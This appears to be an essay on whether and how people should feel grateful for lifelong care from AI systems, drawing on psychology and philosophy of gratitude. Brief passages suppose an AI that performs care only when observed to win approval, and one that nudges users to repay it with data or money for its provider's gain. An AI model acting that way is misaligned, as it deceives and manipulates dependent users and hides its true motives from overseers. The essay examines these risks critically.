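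In 2002 Nadler said that these predictions still needed direct tests. He and Samer Halabi published some in 2006, including tests involving relations between Arab and Jewish Israelis, and the results broadly supported him. On his account, willingness to be helped is ambiguous. If Ruth's whole generation accepted AI care without complaint, that might mean the care was good, or that people had stopped expecting to be anyone's equal.

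The distinction fits Ruth's case only in part. Nobody can teach her to balance her own drugs, because even her doctors can't follow the reasoning, so a full solution is the only help available and needn't be an insult. But the system could teach her which foods her kidneys can cope with and let her do the shopping. Ordering everything for her would save time but make her dependent where she didn't have to be.

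Telling people about their own abilities can also reduce the threat. Nadler reviews experiments in which women learned that they had been given a leadership role because of their sex. They rated their leadership lower than women chosen on merit did, and they chose a less demanding task afterwards. Women who also heard good things about their qualifications did not choose the easier task. Ruth might find her care easier to accept if the system told her, truthfully, how much her daily walk was helping her heart.

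### Support that people don't notice

One way to avoid self-threat is to help without the recipient noticing. The best-known evidence comes from Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler, who in 2000 reported on diaries kept by couples while one partner was under acute stress. People who recognised that their partner had supported them emotionally on a given day tended to be more anxious and depressed. Support that the recipient didn't notice, as when a husband quietly takes over the shopping, did not have these effects. Researchers call this "invisible" support.

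People get more support on bad days, so diaries can't fully rule out that a bad mood is the cause of the support and not its effect. However, in experiments that Bolger and David Amarel published in 2007, students about to give a speech coped better when another student supported them indirectly than when she did so openly. Shrout, Bolger and colleagues, in *The Effects of Daily Support Transactions During Acute Stress*, later looked at the timing of such effects in the diaries of 312 law graduates preparing for the bar examination and their partners. The pattern isn't limited to one set of couples, since other teams have also found that specific acts of support bring no benefit or do some harm.

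Yet people who believe that support is available if they need it tend to be better off. Researchers have long found this contrast puzzling. Part of the explanation may be that it is reassuring to know that a friend would come at three in the morning, but having to call her reminds you that something has gone wrong.

People can't feel grateful for help they don't notice, however much good it does them. A woman who learns years later that her sister had been paying part of her rent might be deeply moved, or she might be angry that her sister had been managing her. Her reaction would probably depend on whether she would have agreed to the help at the time.

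Ruth's system could therefore keep her calmer by hiding most of what it does, and she would thank it less. The lost gratitude might not matter much in itself, but she can't object to help she doesn't notice. She may also overestimate how well she is managing, which would matter if she had to decide whether to change providers. As a compromise, she could know in general that the system is watching over her and look up the details whenever she likes. This would reassure her that support is available without reminding her of her illness every day. Nobody has tested this arrangement on people who stay dependent for decades, and the diary studies cover only a few stressful weeks.

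### Whether powerful people are more grateful

Ruth has much less power than her system or its provider, which could affect how grateful she feels, but studies of how power affects gratitude have found opposite results.

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Eric Anicich and Alice Lee describe four studies they ran with a colleague, Liu. They first looked at 1,272 sets of acknowledgements published in one academic journal over 40 years. Authors with higher professional rank thanked fewer people. Then they used software to measure gratitude in 136,215 comments exchanged by 12,681 Wikipedia editors, and found that administrators, who have extra editing powers, expressed less of it than ordinary editors.

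Junior people may receive more help and so have more to be thankful for. To control for this, the researchers ran a live experiment in which 283 people each played a boss or a subordinate. While a participant worked on a dull writing task, a researcher posing as the person in the other role offered in a chat window to finish it. Everyone was offered the same favour, but bosses expressed less gratitude than subordinates and said they felt less. In a final role-play, bosses expressed less gratitude because they felt more entitled to favours, and subordinates expressed more because they wanted a closer relationship with the other person.

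By contrast, Bartlett, Valdesolo and Arpin (2019), in *The paradox of power*, found that people who felt more powerful tended to be more grateful. They asked 109 people online how grateful they were in general and how much power they felt they had in their relationships, using statements such as "I can get people to listen to what I say". The correlation between the two scores was .49, which means they shared about a quarter of their variation. In a second sample of 194 people, the correlation was .53. People who felt powerful also had higher self-esteem, and the researchers suggest that this helps them see a kindness as a sign that someone values them.

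Bartlett and colleagues' third study is weaker support than its summary implies. They asked about half of 212 people to write about a time when they had power over someone, and the rest to write about the previous day. Writing about power made people feel more powerful but barely changed their gratitude, which averaged 5.52 out of 7, compared with 5.41 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers still report an indirect effect, because people who felt more powerful had higher self-esteem, and those with higher self-esteem were more grateful. But the experiment manipulated only how powerful people felt. The links from power to self-esteem and from self-esteem to gratitude are correlations, and a model in which gratitude raises self-esteem also fitted the data acceptably, though the researchers preferred their own.

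Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team measured. Bartlett's questionnaire measures gratitude in general, whereas Anicich and Lee studied thanks to a particular person for a particular favour. They point out that powerful people may agree more readily that they have much to be thankful for in the abstract. The two teams also measured different kinds of power. A junior clerk with good friends may feel more listened to than her lonely manager does.

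The setting may also matter. People with power over a helper have reason to suspect the helper's motives. In 2012 Inesi, Gruenfeld and Galinsky argued that powerful people tend to see favours as attempts to get something out of them, and so feel less grateful. This suspicion is less likely to arise when someone is answering questions about life as a whole.

But Cai and Yang (2025), in *Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality*, manipulated power in an experiment with 199 people and found that having it increased gratitude. They compared having power with lacking it, whereas Bartlett and colleagues used an ordinary day as the comparison. The difference in gratitude may therefore come partly from how unpleasant it is to lack power, and not only from the effect of having it.

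Ruth could easily fit both patterns. Having so little control might make her less thankful for her life in general, yet she might thank the system for its latest rescue more warmly than her provider's chief executive would. If some of that warmth comes from her weak position and her need to stay on good terms, we can learn little from it about whether the relationship is good.

### Thanks and protest

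Gratitude may also make people less willing to complain. *The Harmful Side of Thanks*, by Inna Ksenofontov and Julia Becker, reports five studies with a total of 825 people. Each study concerned a more powerful person who did wrong and then helped. Thanking that person reduced both people's intention to protest and their actual protest.

*Expressing thanks can hurt disadvantaged groups by reinforcing social hierarchies* (Reynolds, 2019) describes the first of several studies, in which participants played employees who could win lottery tickets by completing tasks. Their manager took the easy tasks for himself and gave them hard or impossible ones, so he kept the tickets. He then offered them easier tasks in the next round. Some participants could choose only replies that thanked him, and others only neutral ones such as "I have read the message". Those who had to thank him were less willing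 to confront him afterwards.

The researchers decided who would give thanks, so the replies themselves probably made the difference. It is less clear whether thanking calmed people down or the chilly neutral replies kept them annoyed. In a second study, 125 people imagined a professor who gave them bad advice on an assignment, marked them down and later raised the grade. The roughly one third who said they would thank him were less inclined to complain. This is only a correlation, and easy-going people may both thank more and complain less. In later studies, women dealt with sexist behavior from a more powerful colleague, and thanks again went with forgiveness and less protest.

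Ksenofontov and Becker trace the effect to forgiveness and to system justification, the tendency to see existing arrangements as fair. They found it in several settings, but these results all come from one team, so they don't count as independent replication. Every story in the studies began with a wrong, so the studies don't show that giving thanks for ordinary good care makes people docile. Reynolds adds that the researchers didn't examine why people give thanks. Someone might thank a boss deliberately, to be in a better position to ask for more.

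Suppose a careless update leaves Ruth ill for a week, and the provider then fixes the fault and gives her a free month. If she writes back to thank the provider, she may become less likely to report what happened, and other patients might not be warned. An official who later asked her how she felt about the provider might hear only praise. A safer complaints process would record the fault before anyone offered her compensation.

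*Gratitude and Self-Benefiting Obedience* (2025) reports two studies in which gratitude seemed to make people more likely to cheat for personal gain, because it made them more obedient. There is also strong evidence that gratitude encourages good behaviour. The two findings may be compatible, because gratitude may make people more responsive to others in general, with results that depend on what others ask for.

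### How thanks looks to other people

The way people give thanks can also change how others see them. *Psychology study reveals how gratitude can backfire on your social standing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a series of studies on this that Kristin Laurin, Kate Guan and Ayana Younge published in 2025. In the first two, about 800 people read about one colleague doing another a favour, such as arranging a meeting with a manager. The person helped replied with either something like "Great, thanks" or "I'm incredibly grateful" and "I really owe you". The favour was the same in both cases, but readers gave the helper more status relative to the person giving thanks after the stronger reply.

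A very brief reply might have seemed rude, so in two further studies the researchers asked about 740 people to classify expressions of thanks as too little, appropriate or too much. The participants then saw thanks from the milder or the stronger end of the appropriate range. They again judged the helper to be higher in rank when the thanks were stronger. The researchers checked whether participants were inferring that the thanker valued the help more or wanted a closer relationship, but neither inference explained the result.

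Results from real messages were more mixed. More than 650 people rated work emails and chats, and they saw senders as lower in rank when a message was mainly about thanks. Extra words of thanks did not reliably lower a sender's perceived rank, and long-winded thankers sometimes seemed more capable, perhaps because managers write that way to encourage staff. Dolan writes that emojis tended to lower perceived rank, but Laurin told him that they had not. She also said that the effects "are not huge". All the participants were American, and customs of thanking vary a good deal between countries.

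These studies are about onlookers, so they don't show that Ruth would feel inferior when she thanks her system. But if she thanked it lavishly every morning, her children might begin to see her as its subordinate and consult it about her instead of asking her. She could then lose some say in her own life, even though the system had never asked for thanks.

### Depending on help for life

People who need help every day with washing, dressing or eating know far more about long-term dependence than students who receive one favour in a laboratory, but researchers were slow to ask them about it. Barry (1995), in *Care-Need and Care-Receivers*, complained that British feminist research on care had left out the experience of people who receive it, particularly older women.

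The Australian sociologist Rose Galvin interviewed people in Australia, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom about the losses they felt on becoming disabled. She used grounded theory, building her explanation from what participants told her instead of starting with a hypothesis. Galvin (2004) reports in *Challenging the need for gratitude* that the main difference between those who came to terms with needing support and those who went on feeling diminished by it was whether they had formal care. People with paid personal assistants tended to feel comfortable and in control. Those who relied on other people's goodwill often felt shame and frustration, and for them gratitude could become "an unbearable state of perpetual obligation".

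Help given out of love can be harder to accept than paid help. A husband may gladly get up at night to turn his wife in bed, but she still has to ask him again the next night, and she may hold back a complaint about how he does it because he didn't have to do it at all. A paid assistant can accept correction without taking it as ingratitude.

Galvin also argues that lack of access to such services is part of what disables people. Her interviews can't establish that paid help caused the difference, because people who can get assistants may also have more money or live in places with better services, and either could make disability easier to bear. But the shame her participants described matches what laboratory studies of self-threat would predict for help that is constant and hard to repay.

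The independent living movement took shape in Berkeley, California, where Ed Roberts and other disabled people opened a Center for Independent Living in 1972. The movement held that independence means deciding how and when one gets help, and has little to do with managing without it. A man who can't dress himself is independent in this sense if he chooses his clothes, sets the time and picks the person who helps him. Activists therefore campaigned for public money to pay assistants whom disabled people would hire, instruct and dismiss themselves. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) includes personal assistance among the services that support a right to live in the community.

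If support is a right, the person receiving it owes nobody special thanks for its existence, much as few people feel indebted to the council for a pavement. Claudia Card's worry about misplaced gratitude applies to people who still lack that right. In the experiments on power, Anicich and Lee found that a sense of entitlement made bosses less grateful, and treated this as a problem for organisations. The movement's position suggests a more favourable view of entitlement, since a woman who needs help to use the toilet may find it a great relief to feel entitled to that help.

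Many disabled thinkers object even to the vocabulary of care. According to *Extraordinary Normalcy*, writers from the Disabled People's Movement argue that terms such as "carer" imply dependency, and other critics say they make care look one-way. *Conceptualising Intensive Caring Activities* notes that disability scholars often prefer to speak of assistance, partly because they thought feminist writers were concerned only with carers. But it also describes how this preference left disability studies reluctant to discuss care at all, and sometimes hostile to the parents of disabled children, whose work doesn't fit the model of a hired assistant.

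A legal right to help doesn't remove every feeling of dependence either. Someone with a generous budget may still be afraid of offending the only assistant who will work on Sundays. But the right means she doesn't have to be pleasant to get her next bath, and she can still be grateful to an assistant who notices that she is low and stays for a cup of tea.

Galvin's comparison combines several advantages, and Ruth might have some without the others. Paid assistants receive something in return for their work, they have agreed to do it, and the disabled person can often tell them what to do or replace them. Ruth pays a monthly fee, and her country might give her a legal right to care. But if only one system can keep her alive, she can't replace it, and she can hardly instruct it about doses that she doesn't understand. The independent living movement campaigned for helpers whom disabled people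 could fire, but people would not be able to fire Hinton's AI mother.

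## Whether an AI can be someone to thank

A disabled man who hires an assistant knows whom to thank when she stays late. Ruth wakes up well because the system changed her doses overnight, but it isn't obvious that anyone did her a kindness. The arguments about her debt assumed that she had a benefactor. If she has none, she owes no gratitude, however much the system helps her.

### Being grateful to someone and being glad of something

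A bride might say she is grateful that it didn't rain on her wedding day and grateful to the friend who drove her to the church. Philosophers call the first propositional gratitude and the second prepositional gratitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they increasingly regard propositional gratitude as simply appreciation. The bride can appreciate the weather without wishing anybody well, but she would hardly be grateful to her friend if she didn't care what happened to her.

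Someone can benefit from another person's action and still have nobody to thank for it. In *Should you be grateful to nature?*, Max Lewis imagines an evil doctor who tries to poison a patient but accidentally injects her with a cure for her disease. The patient will be grateful for the cure, but not to the doctor.

Hebbink, Schinkel and de Ruyter (2023) argue that gratitude without a benefactor is a coherent idea and more than just gladness. If they are right, Ruth can call her feeling gratitude whatever the system is like, but she would still not know whether she owes it to anyone.

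Whether she has someone to thank depends on what is looking after her. It might be a chatbot of the kind people use now, which discusses her symptoms and consoles her when she is low. It might be an unfeeling system, which has run her care for years and has stable aims, including keeping her well, but no experiences. Or it might be a caring system, which has the same abilities and aims but also has experiences and cares what happens to her. This section assumes that today's chatbots feel nothing, which Hinton would dispute. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about current systems and their near successors.

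### Whether a benefactor must be an agent

Most philosophers think that people can owe gratitude only to an agent, meaning something that acts on aims of its own. Sean McAleer doubts this. He points to a prospector in the film *The Treasure of the Sierra Madre* who feels grateful to the mountain where he found gold and wants to repair the damage he did to it. Tony Manela replies that the prospector may simply be glad that he found gold there.

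Karen Bardsley's *Mother Nature and the Mother of All Virtues* (2013) offers a fuller argument against the agency condition. Gratitude often disappears when we learn that someone helped us involuntarily. Bardsley suggests that this may be because we are reluctant to celebrate whatever produced the benefit, and not, as is usually thought, because the helper had no good intention. If she finds $20 in the street, being grateful to the person who dropped it would mean appreciating that person's tendency to lose money. But people stay grateful to a friend who does small kindnesses out of habit, without ever deciding to, because kindness is an admirable part of his character. They are also grateful to rescue dogs, which are probably trying to please their handlers and have never met the person they find.

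Bardsley concludes that gratitude towards something can be fitting if that thing is the source of a valuable benefit that the recipient did not earn, and if the benefit does not come from an accidental or regrettable feature of its character. She thinks the ecosystems that keep people alive can meet both conditions. If so, the unfeeling system probably can too, at least if Ruth's fee doesn't count as earning the care she receives. The chatbot might fail the second condition if its warmth comes from a design meant to keep lonely people talking.

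Manela objected in 2018 with cases that he thinks meet both conditions but call only for appreciation and praise. A pianist who practises next door could be one such case. Her neighbour gets concerts he did nothing to earn, and they come from her discipline, which is neither accidental nor regrettable. He might well praise her playing, but it would be odd to say he owes her gratitude, because she isn't playing for him and may not know he exists.

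Bardsley could deny that this is odd, because she accepts a similar case. Christabel Bielenberg went to the Nazi headquarters to plead for her husband's life and saw a prisoner who stayed calm and courteous while being mistreated. She later wrote that she had felt humbly grateful to him, although he may not have noticed her. But admiration seems to explain most of what Bielenberg felt, and people can admire someone who has done nothing for them.

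Manela allows gratitude towards natural things that show some kind of agency, such as dolphins. Hunt (2021), in *Gratitude Is Only Fittingly Targeted Towards Agents*, argues that gratitude can be more or less fitting. He lists eleven features that make it more fitting, including a benefactor's good will and sacrifice, and says that no single one is necessary. Thanking a blackberry bush for its fruit is more fitting than thanking one that grows only thorns, but still unfitting overall, because almost all the features require an agent. It is doubtful that the chatbot is an agent, because its character can change with its instructions. The unfeeling system is a much better candidate than a bush, because it pursues Ruth's health for years and changes its plans when they fail.

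Bardsley thinks that even if gratitude requires an agent with good intentions, a humble and unselfish joy in unearned benefits would remain appropriate. Steinhart (2021), in *Atheists Giving Thanks to the Sun*, goes further and defends rituals of thanks to impersonal things. Ruth could feel this joy, and practise such rituals if she liked, whatever kind of thing was looking after her.

### Meaning to help

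Most philosophers also require that the benefactor meant to help. Manela says the benefactor must intentionally benefit the recipient, which rules out someone who helps one person by accident while trying to harm another. Patrick Fitzgerald rejects this requirement and argues that the Dalai Lama should perhaps be grateful to the Chinese government, because its persecution gave him a chance to become more virtuous. Manela thinks the Dalai Lama should appreciate the opportunity without being grateful to the people trying to harm him, which seems the more natural description.

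But meaning to help may not be enough. A plumber might fix an old woman's tap for free because he hopes to sell her a boiler. He intends to benefit her, but not for her own sake. Telech (2026), in *Gratitude's Fitting Growth*, holds that gratitude responds to good will, the motivation to promote another's good for reasons that aren't merely instrumental. Lewis, in *On Gratitude to Nature* (2023), drops the requirement that the benefactor intend to help, and instead requires that he care about the recipient for her own sake. Lewis writes in his shorter piece that a benefactor must be able to treat our well-being as a reason to help us, which nature can't do.

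The chatbot probably can't either. When Ruth writes that she is lonely, it produces a sympathetic reply, but a different instruction from its provider might have produced a brisk one. In *Discerning genuine and artificial sociality*, Miyahara and Shimizu discuss Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 took a language model's requests for better treatment seriously. They argue that answering a chatbot's requests just as one would answer a person's is excessive compassion and shows a lack of practical wisdom. Their argument extends to thanks. Ruth does no harm by typing "thank you" out of habit, but if she came to feel that she owed the chatbot something, she would be misjudging her situation. Claudia Card thought that feeling grateful to someone who hasn't earned it can be a sign of servility.

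The unfeeling system is harder to judge. Suppose it reports its own mistakes to Ruth's doctors, even when nobody would have found them, because hiding them might hurt her. It seems to treat her well-being as a reason to act. The system cares about her if caring just means being reliably moved by her good for its own sake, but not if caring requires feeling something. Telech mentions feelings such as distress at another's suffering as one way of showing good will, but his main cases are actions.

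On a related argument, feeling may matter less than people assume. Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, imagine a robot programmed to frown and then attack whoever is nearest. A sensible person backs away because it tends to attack, whether or not it is really angry. Ruth likewise has good reason to rely on the unfeeling system's concern for her. But gratitude, unlike reliance, includes wishing the benefactor well. She could rightly recognise what the system did for her sake, but if nothing can go well or badly for it, the goodwill that normally goes with that recognition would have no object.

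This difficulty doesn't arise for the caring system. Ruth can be pleased when its life goes well, and if it helps her for her own sake, its help expresses good will on any of these accounts.

### Free choice, and care that came from training

A. John Simmons holds that an act must be voluntary to deserve gratitude. If someone helps you only because a third person is pointing a gun at her, you owe her no gratitude. The caring system could be in a similar position if it knew that its provider deleted systems that refused patients. But most philosophers think a benefactor with mixed motives can still deserve gratitude, so the threat might make little difference if the system would have looked after Ruth anyway. Nobody can frighten the unfeeling system into helping, but whether it chooses freely depends on whether acting on its own aims is enough or it must also have been able to reject them.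 The chatbot has few aims of its own.

A more general doubt is whether care produced by training is the system's own, since engineers would presumably reward some behaviour and discourage the rest until the system reliably looked after people. But mothers don't choose to love their babies either. Evolution favoured a tendency to protect the young because animals that had it left more descendants, and a mother's upbringing strengthens or weakens that tendency. Few people would say her child has less to be grateful for as a result, and we would have hardly anyone to thank if we excluded everyone whose care had causes they didn't choose.

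It also doesn't seem to matter that she couldn't have acted differently. A mother who says she couldn't have left her crying baby is telling us how much she loves him. A man who gives away money under a compulsion he hates is acting against what he cares about, and Bardsley's account explains why we react differently to him. Hinton's tired mother clearly isn't compelled in that sense, because she wouldn't choose to lose the instinct that gets her out of bed. A system that would choose to keep its concern for Ruth wouldn't be either. That preference might also come from its training, just as the mother's may come from how her parents raised her.

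Training still differs in some ways from the evolution of parental love. Evolution has no purposes, whereas a company may make a system caring because caring systems sell. But the company's motives don't settle what the system's motives are. Parents might bring up a daughter to be kind so that she will look after them in old age, and her kindness to a stranger would still be kindness. A more serious problem is that training can reward the appearance of care. The system might want approval and have learned that showing concern for Ruth usually wins it. Adults teach children to share partly by praising them, and some children go on sharing when no adult is watching. Ruth would need to know whether her system's concern would also continue unobserved, and Hinton's comparison with Volkswagen suggests how hard that would be to check.

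The provider also keeps control of the AI after training ends. Earp and colleagues argue that an AI system's caring behaviour depends on the choices of its providers and programmers, and so may stop if the payments stop or someone changes the program. A mother's love can also end, for example after a brain injury, but no company can end it by updating software.

Suppose the system abandons Ruth one day. If it does so without hesitation because the provider told it to, then it was probably acting out of obedience all along, and she was wrong to thank it for caring. But if it abandons her because engineers altered it until it no longer cared, its earlier care was still real, much as a mother's would be if a drug later changed her. Ruth can be grateful for that care and furious with the engineers.

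### A helper that had to help

Many philosophers, including Card, Walker and Weiss, think that people owe gratitude only for help that goes beyond duty. On this view, if Ruth has a right to her treatment and the system must provide it, she owes the system no gratitude, just as she owes a cashier none for giving her the correct change.

Lifeguards seem to be a counterexample, because they have a duty to save people, yet the people they save usually feel deeply grateful. The philosopher Daniel Lyons suggested in 1969 that a swimmer may owe his lifeguard nothing for the rescue itself, but may owe him gratitude for freely taking on the duty to rescue people. That reason for gratitude doesn't apply to Ruth's system, which didn't choose its job; if anyone freely took on the duty, it was the provider.

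Simmons thinks an injured stranger owes gratitude to the good Samaritan who stops to help, even though the Samaritan has a duty to stop. The Samaritan resembles Ruth's system more closely than the lifeguard does, because he didn't volunteer for his duty but happened to be on that road. But he could have walked past. Terrance McConnell suggests that people who only do their duty can deserve gratitude when they stand out from the many who fail to do it. If every system helps every patient, no system stands out. It would be strange, though, if the injured owed less gratitude in a town where everyone stops to help than in one where hardly anyone does.

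Seneca's test is more useful here. He thought a dutiful act can deserve gratitude if the helper also had better motives than duty and those motives were decisive. The caring system passes if it would have watched over Ruth's blood results without being required to. The unfeeling system might pass if her health is one of its own aims, but would fail if it was only carrying out instructions. LeCun's hardwired machine and the chatbot would both fail for that reason.

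Lewis's condition is stricter, because he requires care beyond what the recipient can legitimately expect or demand. A human nurse who stays ten minutes after her shift has already done more than her patient could ask. But on this view, it might be very hard for an AI system to earn any gratitude if everyone can rightly expect it to be endlessly devoted.

### Help that costs the giver nothing

Simmons and Weiss argue that we owe gratitude only to a benefactor whose help involved some sacrifice or risk. A captured soldier who resists torture until her companions are safe meets this requirement, and they surely owe her gratitude for what she endured, even if she was only doing her duty. Ruth's system endures nothing when it sets a dose, so it fails the requirement. An omnipotent god would seem to fail it too, but one reply is that even he has opportunity costs, because he chooses to benefit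 one person and not another.

This reply is weak for the god, since an omnipotent being could usually help both people. It works better for Ruth's system, because computing power is limited and any used on her dose can't be used on someone else's. But the loss then falls on another patient, or on the provider that pays for the computers, so the system itself hasn't made a sacrifice.

It is better to reject the condition that a benefactor must sacrifice something to deserve gratitude. Hunt imagines a borrower who asks why he should be grateful for a loan from a woman so rich that it cost her nothing. His complaint makes sense, because a sacrifice would have made gratitude more fitting, but her good will and the benefit to him matter more. Walker, whom Bardsley cites, observed that someone saved from drowning would probably feel deeply grateful even if the rescuer had made almost no effort.

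A giver's sacrifice matters partly because it is evidence of how much they care. Earp and colleagues point out that an AI system's time and attention are much less scarce than a person's, so its caregiving is less of a "costly signal" and may feel less meaningful. They also raise the possibility that love requires giving limited attention to the person loved. The comparison with God fails here because believers already think God is good and don't need a sacrifice to convince them, whereas Ruth can't take her system's goodness for granted. She would learn more by finding out what it does when her health conflicts with something else it is supposed to achieve, such as keeping her provider's costs down.

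How much of a burden it is to help Ruth can also affect how much gratitude she owes. Kant thought that heartfelt benevolence deserves a response even when it leads to no action, and returning the goodwill may be enough. If the caring system helps Ruth with little effort, she might owe it warmth but no great sacrifice. If her calls at three in the morning are a burden to it, she may owe it more. The unfeeling system and the chatbot have no comfort to give up, so helping her could burden them only by setting back their aims.

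### Help that the recipient didn't want

Simmons holds that people don't owe gratitude for benefits forced on them against their will. Fred Berger and others add that unwanted help may show disregard for the recipient's autonomy. An unconscious patient can't want anything, so Simmons counts what she would have wanted if she had not been drunk, ill or ignorant of the facts. McConnell disagrees that the recipient must want the benefit. He thinks a girl who accepts an offer to pay for college owes gratitude even if she doesn't want to go.

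The question is much the same for all three kinds of AI, because it concerns Ruth's wishes and not the AI's inner life. She wants to stay alive, and would presumably want the night-time changes to her doses if she knew about them. She might not want the system to choose her dinner. She doesn't owe thanks to a chatbot that keeps starting conversations she would rather avoid, even if they do her some good.

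Simmons also thinks that people owe nothing if they didn't want help from that particular giver, as when a once-abusive father pays for his son's education. McConnell and Weiss reply that gratitude may be emotionally difficult but still due, especially if the son accepts the money. Ruth might likewise not want help from a company that had bought her local hospital and closed it. Her acceptance would count for less than the son's because, unlike him, she would have died if she had refused.

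### The company behind the system

Even if a system met every condition, Ruth might have others to thank as well. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as layered, because someone who starts using a commercial system also enters a relationship with its provider, whose interests may differ from the user's. They compare this to a nanny, who has a paid arrangement with the parents and a caring relationship with the child, within the limits of her contract.

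If the parents can no longer afford the nanny, they will care how the child takes the news and try to prepare him, and the nanny may care too. Earp and colleagues argue that an AI provider has no such interest in the user for her own sake, though it does have an interest in keeping her engaged. A change to an AI can cause distress even when the provider means well. After the company behind Replika, an AI companion app, changed its software so that companions stopped responding to sexual advances, some users said the update had done them real harm, and some said it had harmed their companions.

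Earp and colleagues see a dilemma in how openly a system should reveal this arrangement. If it keeps reminding people that its care depends on a business, they may feel hurt. If it doesn't, they may believe that it has their interests at heart and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. It could even behave in ways that make people feel they should give something in return, such as more data or money. That would benefit the provider, so Ruth's gratitude to the system would be misdirected.

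Sometimes the provider may deserve gratitude. Walker argued that people can be grateful to institutions such as hospitals and universities, because institutions have purposes and policies and produce their benefits for reasons. Hunt takes no position on whether corporations are agents. If Walker is right, a public health service that built Ruth's system to keep people like her alive could be her benefactor, even if the system was only an instrument. A firm that built it purely for profit would be more like the plumber who wanted to sell a boiler. Some of the firm's employees might still have acted from good will, such as an engineer who gave up a weekend to fix a fault that was making patients ill.

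The provider can't reasonably expect thanks merely for leaving the system switched on. Saul Smilansky argues that we should sometimes be grateful to people for not harming us, for example when their restraint takes effort or goes beyond duty. But a provider that has made itself the only source of Ruth's treatment seems to have a duty not to cut her off.

A later wrong can cancel gratitude, as a later demand for payment can, and McConnell accepts this. For example, you may no longer owe gratitude to someone who gave you a present and then recklessly destroyed it. If the provider withdrew Ruth's care to save money, Ruth might no longer owe it anything for the earlier years. But she would have no reason to withdraw her gratitude from the system that cared for her if it had taken no part in the decision.

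### What payment changes

Bardsley distinguishes benefits that people merit from benefits that they earn. A grandmother may give her grandson $20 for his birthday because he matters to her, but he has no right to demand the money. If she pays him $20 for work in the garden, he has earned it and may ask for it. Earned benefits don't oblige anyone to be grateful, though a gift may come with the exchange. A customer who buys a sweater has no need to be grateful for it, but may be grateful for the salesperson's unusual kindness.

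Ruth likewise earns the care in her contract by paying her monthly fee, but the fee goes to the provider. A nurse also works for pay, and Earp and colleagues note that she would probably stop if the pay stopped, although she may come to care about some of her patients. But the nurse receives her wages, whereas the caring system receives nothing from Ruth's fee. Her payment therefore can't repay the system, just as paying a hotel bill doesn't repay a fellow guest who sat up with you when you were ill. If the system has no experiences and the provider is simply selling a service, Ruth may have paid for everything she received and owe gratitude to nobody.

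Some systems have no company charging a fee. Earp and colleagues expect more people to run openly available models on their own computers, where no provider can change them remotely. If volunteers had released Ruth's system in the hope of helping people with failing kidneys, she would have human benefactors even though they had never heard of her. Telech argues that gratitude can fittingly grow when a kind act later turns out well in a way the giver hoped for. In his example, a boy whose aunt gives him a flute is far more grateful to her in his thirties, when playing it has become his life's work. Ruth's gratitude to the volunteers could grow in the same way with each year that their system kept her alive.

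## How people respond to help from AI so far

Nobody has studied a person in Ruth's position, because no system like hers exists. The closest evidence comes from office workers who imagined an AI tool helping with their job, people who chatted with an AI for a few minutes, and records of real conversations with chatbots. The imagined scenarios show only how people think they would feel. The short experiments end long before anyone could come to depend on the AI, and the records show what people typed but not what they felt or did afterwards. None of these studies measured how indebted people feel to an AI, or how their feelings change over years of relying on one.

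### Help from a chatbot and help from a colleague

In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) tested whether help from an AI produces self-threat, as help from another person can. In their first experiment, 761 full-time workers in the United States imagined preparing a presentation for a client. About half imagined getting help from ChatGPT, and the rest from a colleague called Taylor. In each group, some imagined asking for help, while others imagined a message popping up that began "Hey, let me help you with this."

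Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed with five statements about the helper, for example that it made them question their competence, or that they would probably lose status by using its ideas. A higher average means more self-threat:

| Helper | Requested help | Unrequested help |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| ChatGPT | 2.37 | 2.70 |

People found unrequested help more threatening than requested help, whether it came from Taylor or ChatGPT. The difference was a full point for Taylor but only a third of a point for ChatGPT, where it explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. When people had asked for help, they found ChatGPT's help about half a point more threatening than Taylor's, a difference that explained about 2% of the variation. When they hadn't asked, who helped made no reliable difference.

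These effects are small, and every average is well below 4, the midpoint of the scale. Most participants tended to disagree that the help was threatening, though less firmly in some conditions than in others.

People who felt more threatened were also less willing to accept the help. Harari and Amir argue that the threat made them reluctant. But the experiment varied only who helped and whether anyone had asked for help, so something else about an uninvited message, such as the interruption, could have caused both the feeling of threat and the reluctance. Two of the other comparisons between AI and human help are hard to interpret because people who imagined ChatGPT rated how useful ChatGPT was and whether their company should keep it, while people who imagined Taylor answered the same questions about Microsoft Teams, the program Taylor had used to send the message.

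In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined using an AI add-on to PowerPoint. Average self-threat was 2.47 among those who imagined asking it for help, 2.93 among those who imagined it offering help and waiting for permission, and 2.84 among those who imagined it had already drafted the presentation without asking. The last two figures don't differ reliably, so asking permission did not make unrequested help less threatening. If that held for Ruth, "Shall I pay this bill for you?" might bother her as much as finding that the system had already paid it. She would still have good reason to prefer the question, because it lets her say no.

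These results seem to conflict with a 1974 experiment by Broll and colleagues, in which people liked a helper less when they had needed to ask for help. Both findings could be right, because Broll and colleagues measured liking for the helper, not self-threat. Someone can dislike having to ask for help and still take an uninvited offer as a comment on her work.

### Whether reciprocity explains the difference

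Harari and Amir think requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from a person because norms of reciprocity make help less threatening only when it comes from people. If you ask a colleague for ideas, you can expect to help her with something later, which keeps the two of you on an equal footing. You can't return the favor to ChatGPT, because it has no work of its own for you to help with. Harari and Amir also think unrequested help tends to break these norms whoever gives it, which would explain why it didn't matter who was helping when nobody had asked for help.

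The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it. Nobody asked the participants whether they expected to return the favour, or whether that expectation made them feel better.

There are other possible reasons. One of the five statements was about losing status by using the helper's ideas, and a worker might expect her boss to think less of her for using ChatGPT than for consulting a colleague. She might also be afraid that ChatGPT will eventually replace her. Neither worry is about returning favours. Both should also have made ChatGPT's unrequested help more threatening than Taylor's, and it wasn't. However, an uninvited offer from Taylor may be insulting because it suggests that Taylor has noticed her struggling, whereas people are used to software that pops up for everyone. The two effects could have cancelled out.

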